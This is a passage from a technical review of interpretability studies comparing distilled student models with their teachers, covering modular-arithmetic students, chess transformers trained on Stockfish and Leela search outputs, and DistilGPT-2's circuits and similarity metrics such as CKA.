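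The long problems modulo 50 are harder to classify. Ignoring the early inputs gives the exact answer if later ones have erased their effect, but otherwise it is a guess. Being able to read out the last value does not show how the student got it. The student may have merged the recent updates, tracked them one by one while reading the question, or estimated the value from the last few inputs. Patching helped more for late inputs than for early ones, which is consistent with all three.

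To tell whether the student uses a general method or relies on erasure, one could test it on long lists of inputs such as 3, 7, 9 and 11, which share no factor with 50 and so erase nothing. If it follows every update, it should do about as well as before, but if it relies on erasure, it should do little better than guessing. It already does little better than guessing with prime moduli, where it shows no sign of either method working.

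It is also unclear how much distillation helps the student. On problems with 31 updates, Liang and Pan removed the term that matches the student's state to the teacher's, and the last middle value still appeared. It disappeared when they also stopped training the shared network to write out the steps. So training it to write the steps seems to have mattered more than matching the teacher's state, at least on this task. On Shen and colleagues' word problems, however, the matching term added 19 percentage points.

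A small transformer may not need a teacher to learn to form intermediate values. Liang and Pan's three-layer transformer without written or hidden steps formed the successive intermediate values of five-update problems as it read the inputs, though a five-layer version did not. The CODI student scored higher than the transformer without steps on every modulus, but it also had six extra vectors, so a fairer control would have those vectors and no teacher.

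## Chess transformers trained on the verdicts of a search engine

Stockfish, a chess engine, chooses its moves by searching. It tries each legal move, each reply and each answer to that reply, scores the positions where it stops, and works backwards on the assumption that both players choose what is best for themselves. Suppose White has two possible moves. Black can answer the first with replies that leave White a 90% or 20% chance of winning, and the second with replies that leave 60% or 55%. Black would pick the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth 20% and the second 55%. This method is called minimax search. With alpha-beta pruning, an engine that has already found the 55% can stop examining the first move as soon as it finds the reply that leaves 20%.

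A transformer that scores a move in one pass through its layers cannot repeat a search of this size. If it learns to predict Stockfish's verdicts well, it must do so another way, which may or may not involve working out future moves.

### Fifteen billion verdicts

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained such students in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million games people played on Lichess, a free chess site, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion verdicts, each a percentage chance of winning. Judging the moves one at a time would have taken Stockfish about 24 years.

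The largest student has 270 million parameters in 16 layers. It receives a position and one candidate move as text, and predicts which of 128 bands the winning chance falls into. To play, a program runs the model once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected score.

Stockfish's scores for inferior moves serve a similar purpose to soft labels. Ruoss and colleagues compared small students with 9 million parameters, each trained on 40 million examples. Those that learned from winning chances were about 250 rating points stronger than one that learned only which move was best.

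On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the game points. In blitz, a fast form of chess, the largest student reached 2895 on Lichess against people only, but 2299 against mostly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the first figure grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. In a tournament among programs, the student was rated 412 points below its teacher, Stockfish, which should therefore score about 91% of the game points between them.

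The student's strength was remarkable in early 2024 but is no longer unusual. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks that outperform students of similar size with less computation. Engines that search remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though on a different scale from the student's rating. The student also had help from Stockfish, which chose among its top five moves when they all scored above 99%, because otherwise the student could switch between winning plans without finishing the game.

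### Evidence from the student's play

The student cannot have memorised its training data. The verdicts would take about 107 billion bits to store, at up to 7 bits each, and the student could hold only about 1 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where it had to find every move of the winning line, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training.

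That leaves a large set of heuristics as the main alternative to working out future moves. Some of Ruoss and colleagues' other results hint that the student's method has little in common with search. When they gave Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move, the student's puzzle accuracy stayed about the same, at 83.3% instead of 84.0%. With the number of parameters fixed, accuracy rose from 79.5% with 8 layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell back to 79.5% with 32, although a network that worked out one future move after another should benefit from more layers. But both experiments used students with 9 million parameters, and their small size may have been what limited accuracy.

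One game provides more direct evidence. The student rated a capture by Black's rook as good for Black, while Stockfish's analysis favoured White. After White took the rook on the next move, the student's assessment switched to match Stockfish's. Minimax search values a move by the position that best play leads to, so the student's two assessments would have agreed if the first had been based on the position after the recapture. Most of the student's losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder of this general sort.

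### Unfamiliar boards

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, uses the rules of standard chess but shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on each player's back row, so memorised openings are useless. Ruoss and colleagues tested only their smallest student on it. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, describe a collapse on Chess960 in the 270-million-parameter student, but their experiment did not measure its play. They trained probes on standard positions to recognise six strategic concepts from the student's internal states, including the knight outpost, a secure square for a knight deep in the opponent's half. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. With their best method,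 accuracy on outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They report a general drop of 10–20% and conclude that the student relies on memorised patterns, but the drops in their individual results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6.

These drops are weak evidence about the student's method. A probe can pick up something peculiar to standard positions and then fail on others, even if the network handles both well. Lomasov and colleagues also found that the concepts became much harder to decode in the later layers on standard chess, where the student plays well. A probe's success at decoding a human concept is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the student's move.

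Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different student, which also has 270 million parameters but learned only Stockfish's best move in each position. They removed from its training data every board that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested it on such boards and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

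| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

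The student almost always follows the rules on boards unlike any in its training data. All its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which may not move because that would expose their own king. It made such errors in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pin. It is less reliable at finding good moves, and on the boards with many knights it almost never found Stockfish's choice. The 88.8% for Chess960 is less impressive than it looks, because a starting position offers at most about 20 legal moves.

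In full games, this student's Lichess rating was about the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from about 105 points above the average opponent in standard chess to about 130 below in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest the results differ because people also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position. The two Lichess ratings also come from different pools of players. The matches against Stockfish are therefore the better test, and they support the conclusion of Ruoss and colleagues that strength drops substantially. The drop can't come only from the first few moves, because full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side before these games began.

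The 2025 studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mészáros and colleagues have good evidence that their student learned general rules for how pieces move. The loss of playing strength supports Lomasov and colleagues' view that such students depend on familiar arrangements to judge which legal move is best. Neither study shows whether a student works out future moves, because neither changed the student's internal states.

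### A move two turns ahead in Leela

The best evidence on whether a chess network considers future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine that combines a neural network with a different kind of search. The search follows promising moves forward, returns most often to those that turn out well, and normally plays the move it has visited most. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, with the search switched off. The network had learned to predict how an earlier network's searches divided their visits among the legal moves, so it too was distilled from a search, with soft labels.

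This network has one position in its sequence for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes its internal states easier to interpret. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook move should affect its choice of the knight move.

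For each puzzle, the researchers altered a square or a piece so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then copied the state of one square at a time from the run on the altered board into the run on the original. When they did this after layer 10 for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

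They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting the single relevant weight to zero did more damage than zeroing all the others, and in over 10% of puzzles it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5.

A network that recognised a familiar mating pattern around h4 might also keep important information there. Another ablation makes this explanation less likely. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the paths of particular pieces, such as rooks or knights. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from reading the rook's future square, except from the square where the rook still stood. Across piece types, such ablations cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while ablating the heads for other pieces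 had little effect. The network apparently computes what the piece would do on a square it has not yet reached.

A probe predicted the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This is the weakest of the three results because each puzzle has one forced line, and much of that line may be predictable from the position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects from the fifth move and weaker ones from the seventh. In positions with two good lines, corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, so it does not always follow a single line. The mechanism also varies with the position. The head described above mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the first move had just reached. When all three moves landed on different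 squares, no single head had a strong effect. Puzzles with this kind of capture made up 83% of Jenner and colleagues' selected set but 47% of the original set, so their averages overstate the strength of these effects in puzzles generally.

In a minimax search, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply. But Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a reply on a square of its own had a significant direct effect, although probes could read some information about the replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply does not make the first move look worse. It is also possible that the network mostly links its own moves together and gives little weight to alternative defences.

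### Solutions that the last layer overrides

The network may find the winning line but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied an adapted logit lens to the same Leela network and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles. The third move's square still had a large causal effect, and a probe could still read that move in up to 79% of cases.

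In the forgotten puzzles, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe moves. Using positions from ordinary play, they found the direction in its internal states that made the output favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then steered the network the opposite way just before its last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, accuracy rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random directions produced.

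The steering result does not fully distinguish between removing an obstacle and adding a new bias. With steering, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so making a network more aggressive would help even where it had computed nothing. A narrower ablation is more convincing. It cut the single attention weight in forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first just before the last layer, and that move lost first place in 30% of cases.

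The search that produces Leela's training targets would not have made these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it, the right move received 93% of the visits on average. But the preference for safety is probably useful in most games, since the last layer, where most of the overriding happens, raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268.

Miłosz and colleagues found a similar tension in a newer Leela network. When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. Further training on puzzles alone improved its tactics more than any other method they tried but lowered its rating by about 260 points, so puzzle accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well a network plays.

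### A mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced individual decisions in that newer network. For each MLP and attention layer, they trained a sparse replacement that reproduces the layer's output from a few active features at a time. They then changed features one by one to see which affected a given move.

The main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. Any program that searched one move ahead would have found the mate.

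The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and a knight blocks Black's rook on f7 from capturing it. One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers. It was active on the knight's square but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook guarded that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This intervention is similar to inserting a false "no carry" into an addition problem.

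The evidence for the bishop is weaker. Blocking the attention that carries information from d3 to h7 in three features reduced the probability only to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution reduced it to 0.7%, but this stronger intervention may have done more general damage.

White's pawn on g2 plays no part in the mate, but ablating the feature that detects it raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, about the same as removing the pawn from the board. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model giving too much weight to defence. The effect is clear, but their explanation is less certain because it involves several features.

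They also compared the 100 most influential features for the network's two leading moves. On average the two sets overlapped by 7%, and by only 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. So the network seems to assess candidate moves largely in parallel, with separate features for each. It can do this using real intermediate quantities, such as which squares a rook guards, without searching through future positions.

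### Search, look-ahead or patterns

The Leela networks do not appear to run anything like their teacher's search. The older one computes with future moves in some hard tactical positions, especially when it sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it and a strong follow-up exists. This is real computation by a shallower method than the teacher's. The method skips steps, as an exact shortcut does, but it sometimes fails. In quiet positions the network may rely entirely on heuristics. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely and do not claim that the network uses it elsewhere.

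None of this establishes how Ruoss and colleagues' student works. Jenner and colleagues note that its architecture and strength are similar to their network's, so it may look ahead too. But it takes the board as a line of text and scores one move at a time, while Leela's network has a token position for each square and scores all moves together. The student's accuracy on new puzzles makes some look-ahead plausible, particularly when a sacrifice looks bad until the following moves are considered. Its reversal over the captured rook shows that any look-ahead is unreliable, and the smaller student's results on Chess960 suggest that much of its performance depends on familiar positions.

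It is also unclear whether training on a search's output causes a network to develop look-ahead. One could test this by training a second Leela network on the same positions, with only the games' final results as targets, and repeating Jenner and colleagues' interventions on it.

A researcher could first test the Stockfish student without access to its internals by having it score a sacrifice, then playing out the sacrifice and each possible reply and having it score the follow-ups. If it gives the sacrifice 30% but gives some follow-up at least 90% after every reply, its first score did not reflect those follow-ups. Where the scores do agree, patching the square of the follow-up should lower the sacrifice's score and leave the scores of unrelated moves unchanged.

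## DistilGPT-2: two number tasks that survive and a name task that fails

DistilGPT-2 is easier to compare with its teacher than the chess students are, because both are ordinary language models and researchers had already traced several of the teacher's circuits. The teacher is the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. The student, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2019, has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Both have 12 attention heads per layer and use vectors of 768 numbers, so their components have the same shape.

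Haskins and Adams compared the two models mainly on continuing a number sequence. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared them on picking a later year and on naming the recipient of a gift. The student does both number tasks fairly well and fails at the name task. Both studies conclude that distillation reorganised the teacher's circuits, but the way Hugging Face set the student's starting weights is a simpler explanation for much of their evidence.

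Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so "head 9.1" means head 1 in layer 9.

### Continuing a number sequence

The prompts contain four increasing numbers with other words around them, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and stop just before the fifth number. Haskins and Adams measured the logit difference between the right number and the last number shown. It was 6.11 for the teacher and 3.75 for the student, so the teacher assigns the right number about 450 times the probability of a repeat, and the student about 43 times.

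To find each model's circuit, the researchers replaced one component at a time with its average over scrambled prompts, and kept the components whose replacement reduced the logit difference by at least 20%. Removing the whole circuit lowered the logit difference to about −0.3 in both models, while keeping only the circuit reduced it by about a fifth in each.

Three heads have similar roles in the two models. A detection head encodes the sequence by attending from each number to the one before it. A mover head carries the numbers to the final position. A successor head at that position attends to the last number and, together with nearby MLPs, raises the score of the next number in the sequence.

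| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Teacher's loss without it | Student's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Moves them to the end | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% (2.5 logits) | 73% (2.7 logits) |
| Favours the next number | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% (2.1 logits) | 78% (2.9 logits) |

Haskins and Adams attribute the student's larger losses to a lack of backup heads. The percentages exaggerate the contrast because the student starts from a lower score. Removing the mover head lowers both models' scores by about the same number of logits. But with any one of these heads removed, the teacher still scores about as high as the intact student, while the student without its detection head gives the right number only 1.6 times the probability of a repeat.

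Removing one component lowered the student's score by an average of 12.2% and the teacher's by 3.1% across all heads and MLPs. Most of this fourfold gap is expected because the student is smaller and weaker. It has 78 components to the teacher's 156, so each should contribute about twice as large a share, and its lower starting score inflates the percentages by a further factor of about 1.6.

To further check the heads' roles, Haskins and Adams restored one head's output at a time in runs on scrambled prompts. In both models, the mover head recovered more than six times as much as any other head in its layer. They also translated the successor heads' outputs into words. The correct next number was among the student head's five highest-scoring tokens in 97% of prompts, compared with about 5% for the student's average head.

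The student therefore finds the last number in the prompt, carries it to the end and works out the next one. The last step could be a lookup in a stored list of successors, like the table of single-digit products in long multiplication, but the model still has to find which number to look up. It can do this when the sequence is in digits, but it has no general method for continuing a count. When the prompts used number words instead, the teacher's logit difference was 3.81 and the student's was −1.64. After "four, five, six, seven", the student gives "seven" a higher logit than "eight".

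### Picking a later year

Faumi and Sumanathilaka used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 makes sense. The teacher got 94.0% right and the student 87.3%. The teacher gave later years a total probability of 0.855, and the student 0.750.

Accuracy is weak evidence that a model compares the years here, because one that always answered 99 would almost never be wrong. Patching is more informative. Faumi and Sumanathilaka ran both models on corrupted prompts, then restored the original output of one early head at a time. In the teacher, heads 0.1 and 1.5 encode the start year, and restoring them recovered 61% and 56% of the probability that the corruption had removed. The same-numbered heads in the student recovered 52% and 47%. The student's answer therefore depends on the start year and is not simply a late year every time.

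In the teacher, head 9.1 then attends to the last two digits of the start year and helps with the comparison. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that head 4.1 contributes more to the student's answer than the student's other heads do, and that its attention pattern closely matches that of the teacher's head, with a mean correlation of r = 0.945. On one prompt with the year 1804, the teacher's head gave the "04" an attention weight of 0.870 and the student's gave it 0.871. On a prompt with 1505, the weights differed more, at 0.085 for the teacher and 0.233 for the student.

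The correlation of 0.945 is hard to judge without a figure for pairs of unrelated heads, which the study does not give. Many heads in models like these send most of their attention to the first token, which would make even unrelated patterns correlate. On the name task, the same measure reached 0.78 for a student head that did not perform the teacher head's function at all. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also acknowledge that they did not trace the path from the early heads to the comparison and on to the answer.

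Heads 9.1 and 4.1 are also the successor heads in the number-sequence task. Haskins and Adams' ablation shows that the student uses head 4.1 for something numerical, which provides some of the causal evidence that the year study lacks. But the two tasks are not independent cases of survival, because they depend on the same pair of heads.

### Naming the recipient of a gift

In the third task, called indirect object identification, the model reads a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to" and has to answer "Mary". An earlier study by Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 does this with 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John's name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads, called name movers, away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

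The teacher got 94.8% of Faumi and Sumanathilaka's prompts right, while the student got 35.2%. Guessing between the two names would give 50%, so the student tends to choose the giver. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name appears more often, since the giver's name appears twice and the recipient's once, but they did not test this. The giver's name is also the most recent, so a preference for recent names would produce the same mistakes. One could separate these explanations by mentioning Mary three times before John's second appearance. The student should then answer "Mary" if it favours the more frequent name and "John" if it favours the most recent one.

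Their description of the student as "actively misled" overstates a mild bias. The student's mean logit difference was −0.47, so the recipient was about 63% as likely as the giver on a typical prompt, and results varied a lot between prompts. Haskins and Adams found a similar failure, with a logit difference of −0.29 on 100 prompts.

### Which layers the student started with

Hugging Face's developers say in *Distil*, the notes that accompany their distillation code, that good starting weights are crucial and that they took DistilBERT's from a few layers of its teacher, BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. They say they applied the same method to GPT-2, and Hugging Face's *DistilGPT2*, the model's official description, also refers to DistilBERT's training procedure. The teacher's layers fit into the student unchanged because both models use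 vectors of the same length.

Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, give the list of layers for DistilBERT. If Hugging Face used the same list for GPT-2, the student started out like this:

| Student's layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from teacher's layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The matched heads fit this list exactly. Copying layer 4 into layer 2 turns head 4.4 into head 2.4, and likewise 7.11 becomes 3.11 and 9.1 becomes 4.1. On the name task, Haskins and Adams found a fourth pair, 4.11 and 2.11, which both attend to the previous token and have almost identical attention patterns. If the matches had nothing to do with copying, each pair would have about a 1 in 12 chance of sharing a head number, and all four would do so about once in 20,700.

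Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the copying as taking every other layer. Taken literally, that would mean layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so head 9.1 would not have been copied to 4.1. Both models are public, so anyone could find out which layers were copied by comparing the weights layer by layer, since the student's weights should still resemble the ones they started from.

Hugging Face did not copy the teacher's layers 1 and 8, so the student probably never had two components that Haskins and Adams could not find in it. The first is head 1.5, which encodes the previous number at each point in the sequence. Haskins and Adams suggested that distillation dropped it because few tasks need it. The second is MLP 8, which slightly favours repeating the last number. They took its absence as a sign that distillation filters out unhelpful behaviour. If the student never had these components, their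 absence is little evidence of what distillation discards.

### What is left of remapping

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that the student actively remapped the teacher's comparison head into a shallower layer. More likely, Hugging Face copied the head there before training started, and training kept it working there. The inherited weights are therefore a confound. The student may well compute the way the teacher does, but the resemblance is poor evidence that distillation taught it to.

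Training made the successor head that the student inherited more specialised. The teacher's head favours the next number, but it also puts the last number shown among its top five tokens in 59% of prompts. The student's head puts the last number there in only 4%. The student trained on both ordinary text and the teacher's soft labels, so we don't know which of the two caused the change.

Haskins and Adams make a stronger case for the student's MLP 4, which resembles both MLP 9 and MLP 10 in the teacher, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. They conclude that it merged the work of the two. Its resemblance to MLP 9 probably comes from copying, but layer 10 was not copied, so the student may have learned to replace some of that layer's work. Testing that conclusion also requires measuring the similarity between the teacher's MLPs 9 and 10, because if they resemble each other, a copy of one would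 resemble both without any merging.

Some results don't fit the copying account. The student's head 1.5 should come from the teacher's head 2.5, yet it mattered for the start year almost as much as the teacher's head 1.5 did. This may be remapping, in which training gave a copied head the job of a missing one. Or the teacher's head 2.5 may already have had a similar effect, which patching that head would show. In DistilBERT, Haskins and Adams matched BERT's number-detecting head 4.2 with the student's head 1.9, where copying would predict 2.2. That may also be reorganisation, but DistilBERT can barely do the number task, so its heads are hard to match reliably.

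Li and colleagues ran part of the control experiment needed to answer these questions. They built a six-layer GPT-2 from the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and trained it on ordinary text without a teacher. On Wikipedia articles, their model had a perplexity of 45.19 and DistilGPT-2 had 45.26. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Their model trained for 35 hours on eight GPUs, while Hugging Face reports a week on the same number for DistilGPT-2. After both models were trained further on the Wikipedia articles, DistilGPT-2 did better, with 21.13 against 22.61, so distillation may have helped somewhat. But copied layers and ordinary training seem to be enough for most of what DistilGPT-2 can do.

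Nobody seems to have looked for the number heads in a model like Li and colleagues'. Ideally, such a model would be built with DistilGPT-2's layers and tested before and after training. If the detection, mover and successor heads already had recognisable functions before training, they were inherited. Training a second student from random weights with the usual distillation would show whether soft labels alone can produce such a circuit.

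### Name heads that were probably copied

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the student's failure on names to its lack of depth. They count 19 of the heads in the teacher's name circuit, all in layers 6 to 11, as "structurally absent" from the student, whose layers end at 5. But the student's upper three layers probably started as copies of the teacher's layers 7, 9 and 11, which would mean that 11 of the 19 heads were present when training began. Those 11 include three of the five name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 11.2, which would have become 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2 in the student.

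The same problem affects the heads they did test. They patched seven student heads with the same numbers as teacher heads in layers 0 to 5 and found negligible effects. Only the two in layer 0 would be copies of the teacher heads with the same numbers. The student's head 5.5, for example, would come from the teacher's 11.5 and not from the teacher's 5.5, which is an induction head (a head that looks back to what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token). The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the student kept the early part of the circuit.

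They also searched for a student head that had taken over the name movers' role. For each name mover, they looked for the most similar attention pattern among the 20 student components that contribute most directly to the answer. The matches were heads 0.1 and 1.6, neither of which favoured the recipient. The search was reasonable because the role might have moved anywhere, but it did not test heads 4.6, 4.9 and 5.2 individually.

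Haskins and Adams came closer to finding the inherited heads, though they weren't looking for them. They matched the teacher's name mover 9.9 with the student's head 5.2, which attends to the recipient in a similar pattern but much more weakly. Copying would put another of the teacher's name movers, 11.2, at head 5.2. They also matched the teacher's induction head 5.5 with the student's head 3.10, where copying would put another of the teacher's induction heads, 7.10. The student apparently has weakened versions of several parts of the circuit, but together they don't form a working circuit.

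The name task may fail because the student's induction heads cannot pass information to its S-inhibition heads. In the teacher, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 can pass information to the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. The student lost layers 5 and 6, and the induction and S-inhibition heads it did receive both come from layer 7. Heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot read each other's output. The number-sequence circuit avoided this problem because its heads in layers 4, 7 and 9 became heads in layers 2, 3 and 4, which kept them in order. This explanation is untested, and it may be incomplete because the S-inhibition heads could still receive information from layer 0.

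Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its critical steps fit within the student's depth. A method that needs many steps in sequence can fail in a model with too few layers, but six layers can be enough for this task. DistilBERT also has six, and it prefers the recipient, with a logit difference of 3.69 on Haskins and Adams' 100 prompts and about 1.35 on their larger sample. It can read a sentence in both directions, which may allow a different method. Still, DistilGPT-2 may have failed because it received an unsuitable selection of layers and training did not repair the damage, rather than because it had too few layers.

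Using Li and colleagues' method, one could build six-layer students from different selections of the teacher's layers, train them in the same way, and compare them on the name task. If a student that keeps layers 5, 7 and 9 in order succeeds, limited depth did not cause DistilGPT-2's failure.

### What CKA measures

Overall measures of the student would not have revealed its trouble with names. On simple children's stories, its perplexity is 17.55, compared with 11.54 for the teacher, so it is a weaker model but still writes fluent text. The CKA results are even more reassuring.

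To calculate CKA, researchers run both models on the same inputs and record the state of one layer in each. X is the table of the teacher's states, with one row per input, and Y is the student's. The product XXᵀ gives a similarity for every pair of inputs, according to the teacher, and YYᵀ does the same for the student. CKA measures how well the two sets of similarities agree:

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(XXᵀ, YYᵀ) / √( HSIC(XXᵀ, XXᵀ) · HSIC(YYᵀ, YYᵀ) )

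HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other. The denominator scales the result so that identical arrangements score 1. Rotating all of a model's states or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the score, so two models can score high even if they use different directions for the same information.

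Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared layers at similar relative depths and found a CKA of 0.9998 for the early layers, 0.967 for the middle ones and 0.790 for the late ones. When they compared layers with the same number, CKA fell to 0.314 at layer 5. They conclude that the student compresses the teacher's whole sequence of steps instead of cutting it short. Copying would also produce this pattern, because the student's layer 5 started as a copy of the teacher's layer 11.

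A high score can also hide a missing variable. Suppose both models record the topic of a text along one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, and the teacher also records which name has been repeated along another direction, with a standard deviation of 1. The student has no trace of the second variable. For states with the mean removed, CKA depends on the squares of the variances, so the score is

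100² / ( √(100² + 1²) · 100 ) = 0.99995

The student could not solve the name task from these states, but the two models would be practically identical as measured by CKA. Some researchers train students to increase their CKA with the teacher, so the same problem could affect training. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also averaged each model's states over all the tokens in a story. A signal that matters only at the last word of a sentence about a gift would barely change that average.

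### An alignment score that a failed task can pass

Haskins and Adams designed their own measure to avoid this weakness by taking into account which components a task depends on. They first give each component c an influence score:

I(c) = (drop in logit difference when c is ablated) / (largest such drop in that model)

If removing a component improves the result, its influence counts as zero. They then match each teacher component with the most similar student component of the same type. For heads, the similarity S is the cosine similarity between their average outputs, and for MLPs it compares the three main directions in which their outputs vary. Several teacher components can share the same match. If M is the set of matched pairs of a teacher component t and a student component s, the alignment score is

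A = (1/|M|) · Σ S(t, s) · (1 − |I(t) − I(s)|)

A pair scores well if its members produce similar outputs and are about equally important in their models. Haskins and Adams recommend the score for choosing between students that do a task about equally well. The table shows their results for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, with each model's logit difference calculated from the mean and gap they report.

| Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment score |
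|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequence in digits | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| Number sequence in words | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
| Recipient of a gift | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |

The student prefers the wrong answer on two of the three tasks, yet the scores barely differ. Haskins and Adams would reply that the score measures internal similarity, not performance, and they argue that the two often diverge. A student could share most of its teacher's steps and fail at the last one. But a practitioner would be wrong to conclude from a score of 0.918 that the teacher's method of finding the recipient had survived.

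The main reason is that the formula weights every pair equally, whether or not its components matter to the task. GPT-2 has 156 heads and MLPs, and most contribute little to any one task. Suppose only six affect the task, each with an influence of 1, and their matches in the student have an influence of 0. If the other 150 pairs have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, the score is 150 × 0.95 / 156, or 0.91, although none of the six components that mattered has survived in the student. Weighting each pair by the teacher component's influence would make the score zero.

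A second problem is that dividing by the largest drop gives the most influential component in any model a score of 1, even if the model cannot do the task. In a student that already prefers the giver's name, an "influential" component may be one whose removal strengthens that preference. High similarities are also unsurprising, because each teacher component gets its best match and the student's components probably started as copies of the teacher's.

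When Haskins and Adams added random noise to the student's internal states, the score fell steadily to about 0.2. This shows that the score responds to general damage, which is easier to detect than the loss of one circuit. In a separate check on the number sequences, they tried other ways of scaling the influences and matching the components. The three pairs of models they studied always kept the same order, but the score for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. Their standard version gave 0.865 with 100 prompts and 0.945 with 384. That difference is three times as large as the difference in score between the number task the student can do and the name task it cannot.

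### Features in the teacher's dictionary

Faumi and Sumanathilaka also applied sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 to both models and measured how closely each feature's activity in the student correlated with its activity in the teacher on the same text. They call this correlation feature survival. Between layers with the same number, it fell from 0.339 at layer 0 to 0.086 at layer 5. Between the teacher's layer 11 and the student's layer 5, it was 0.529, and the features were about half as active in the student.

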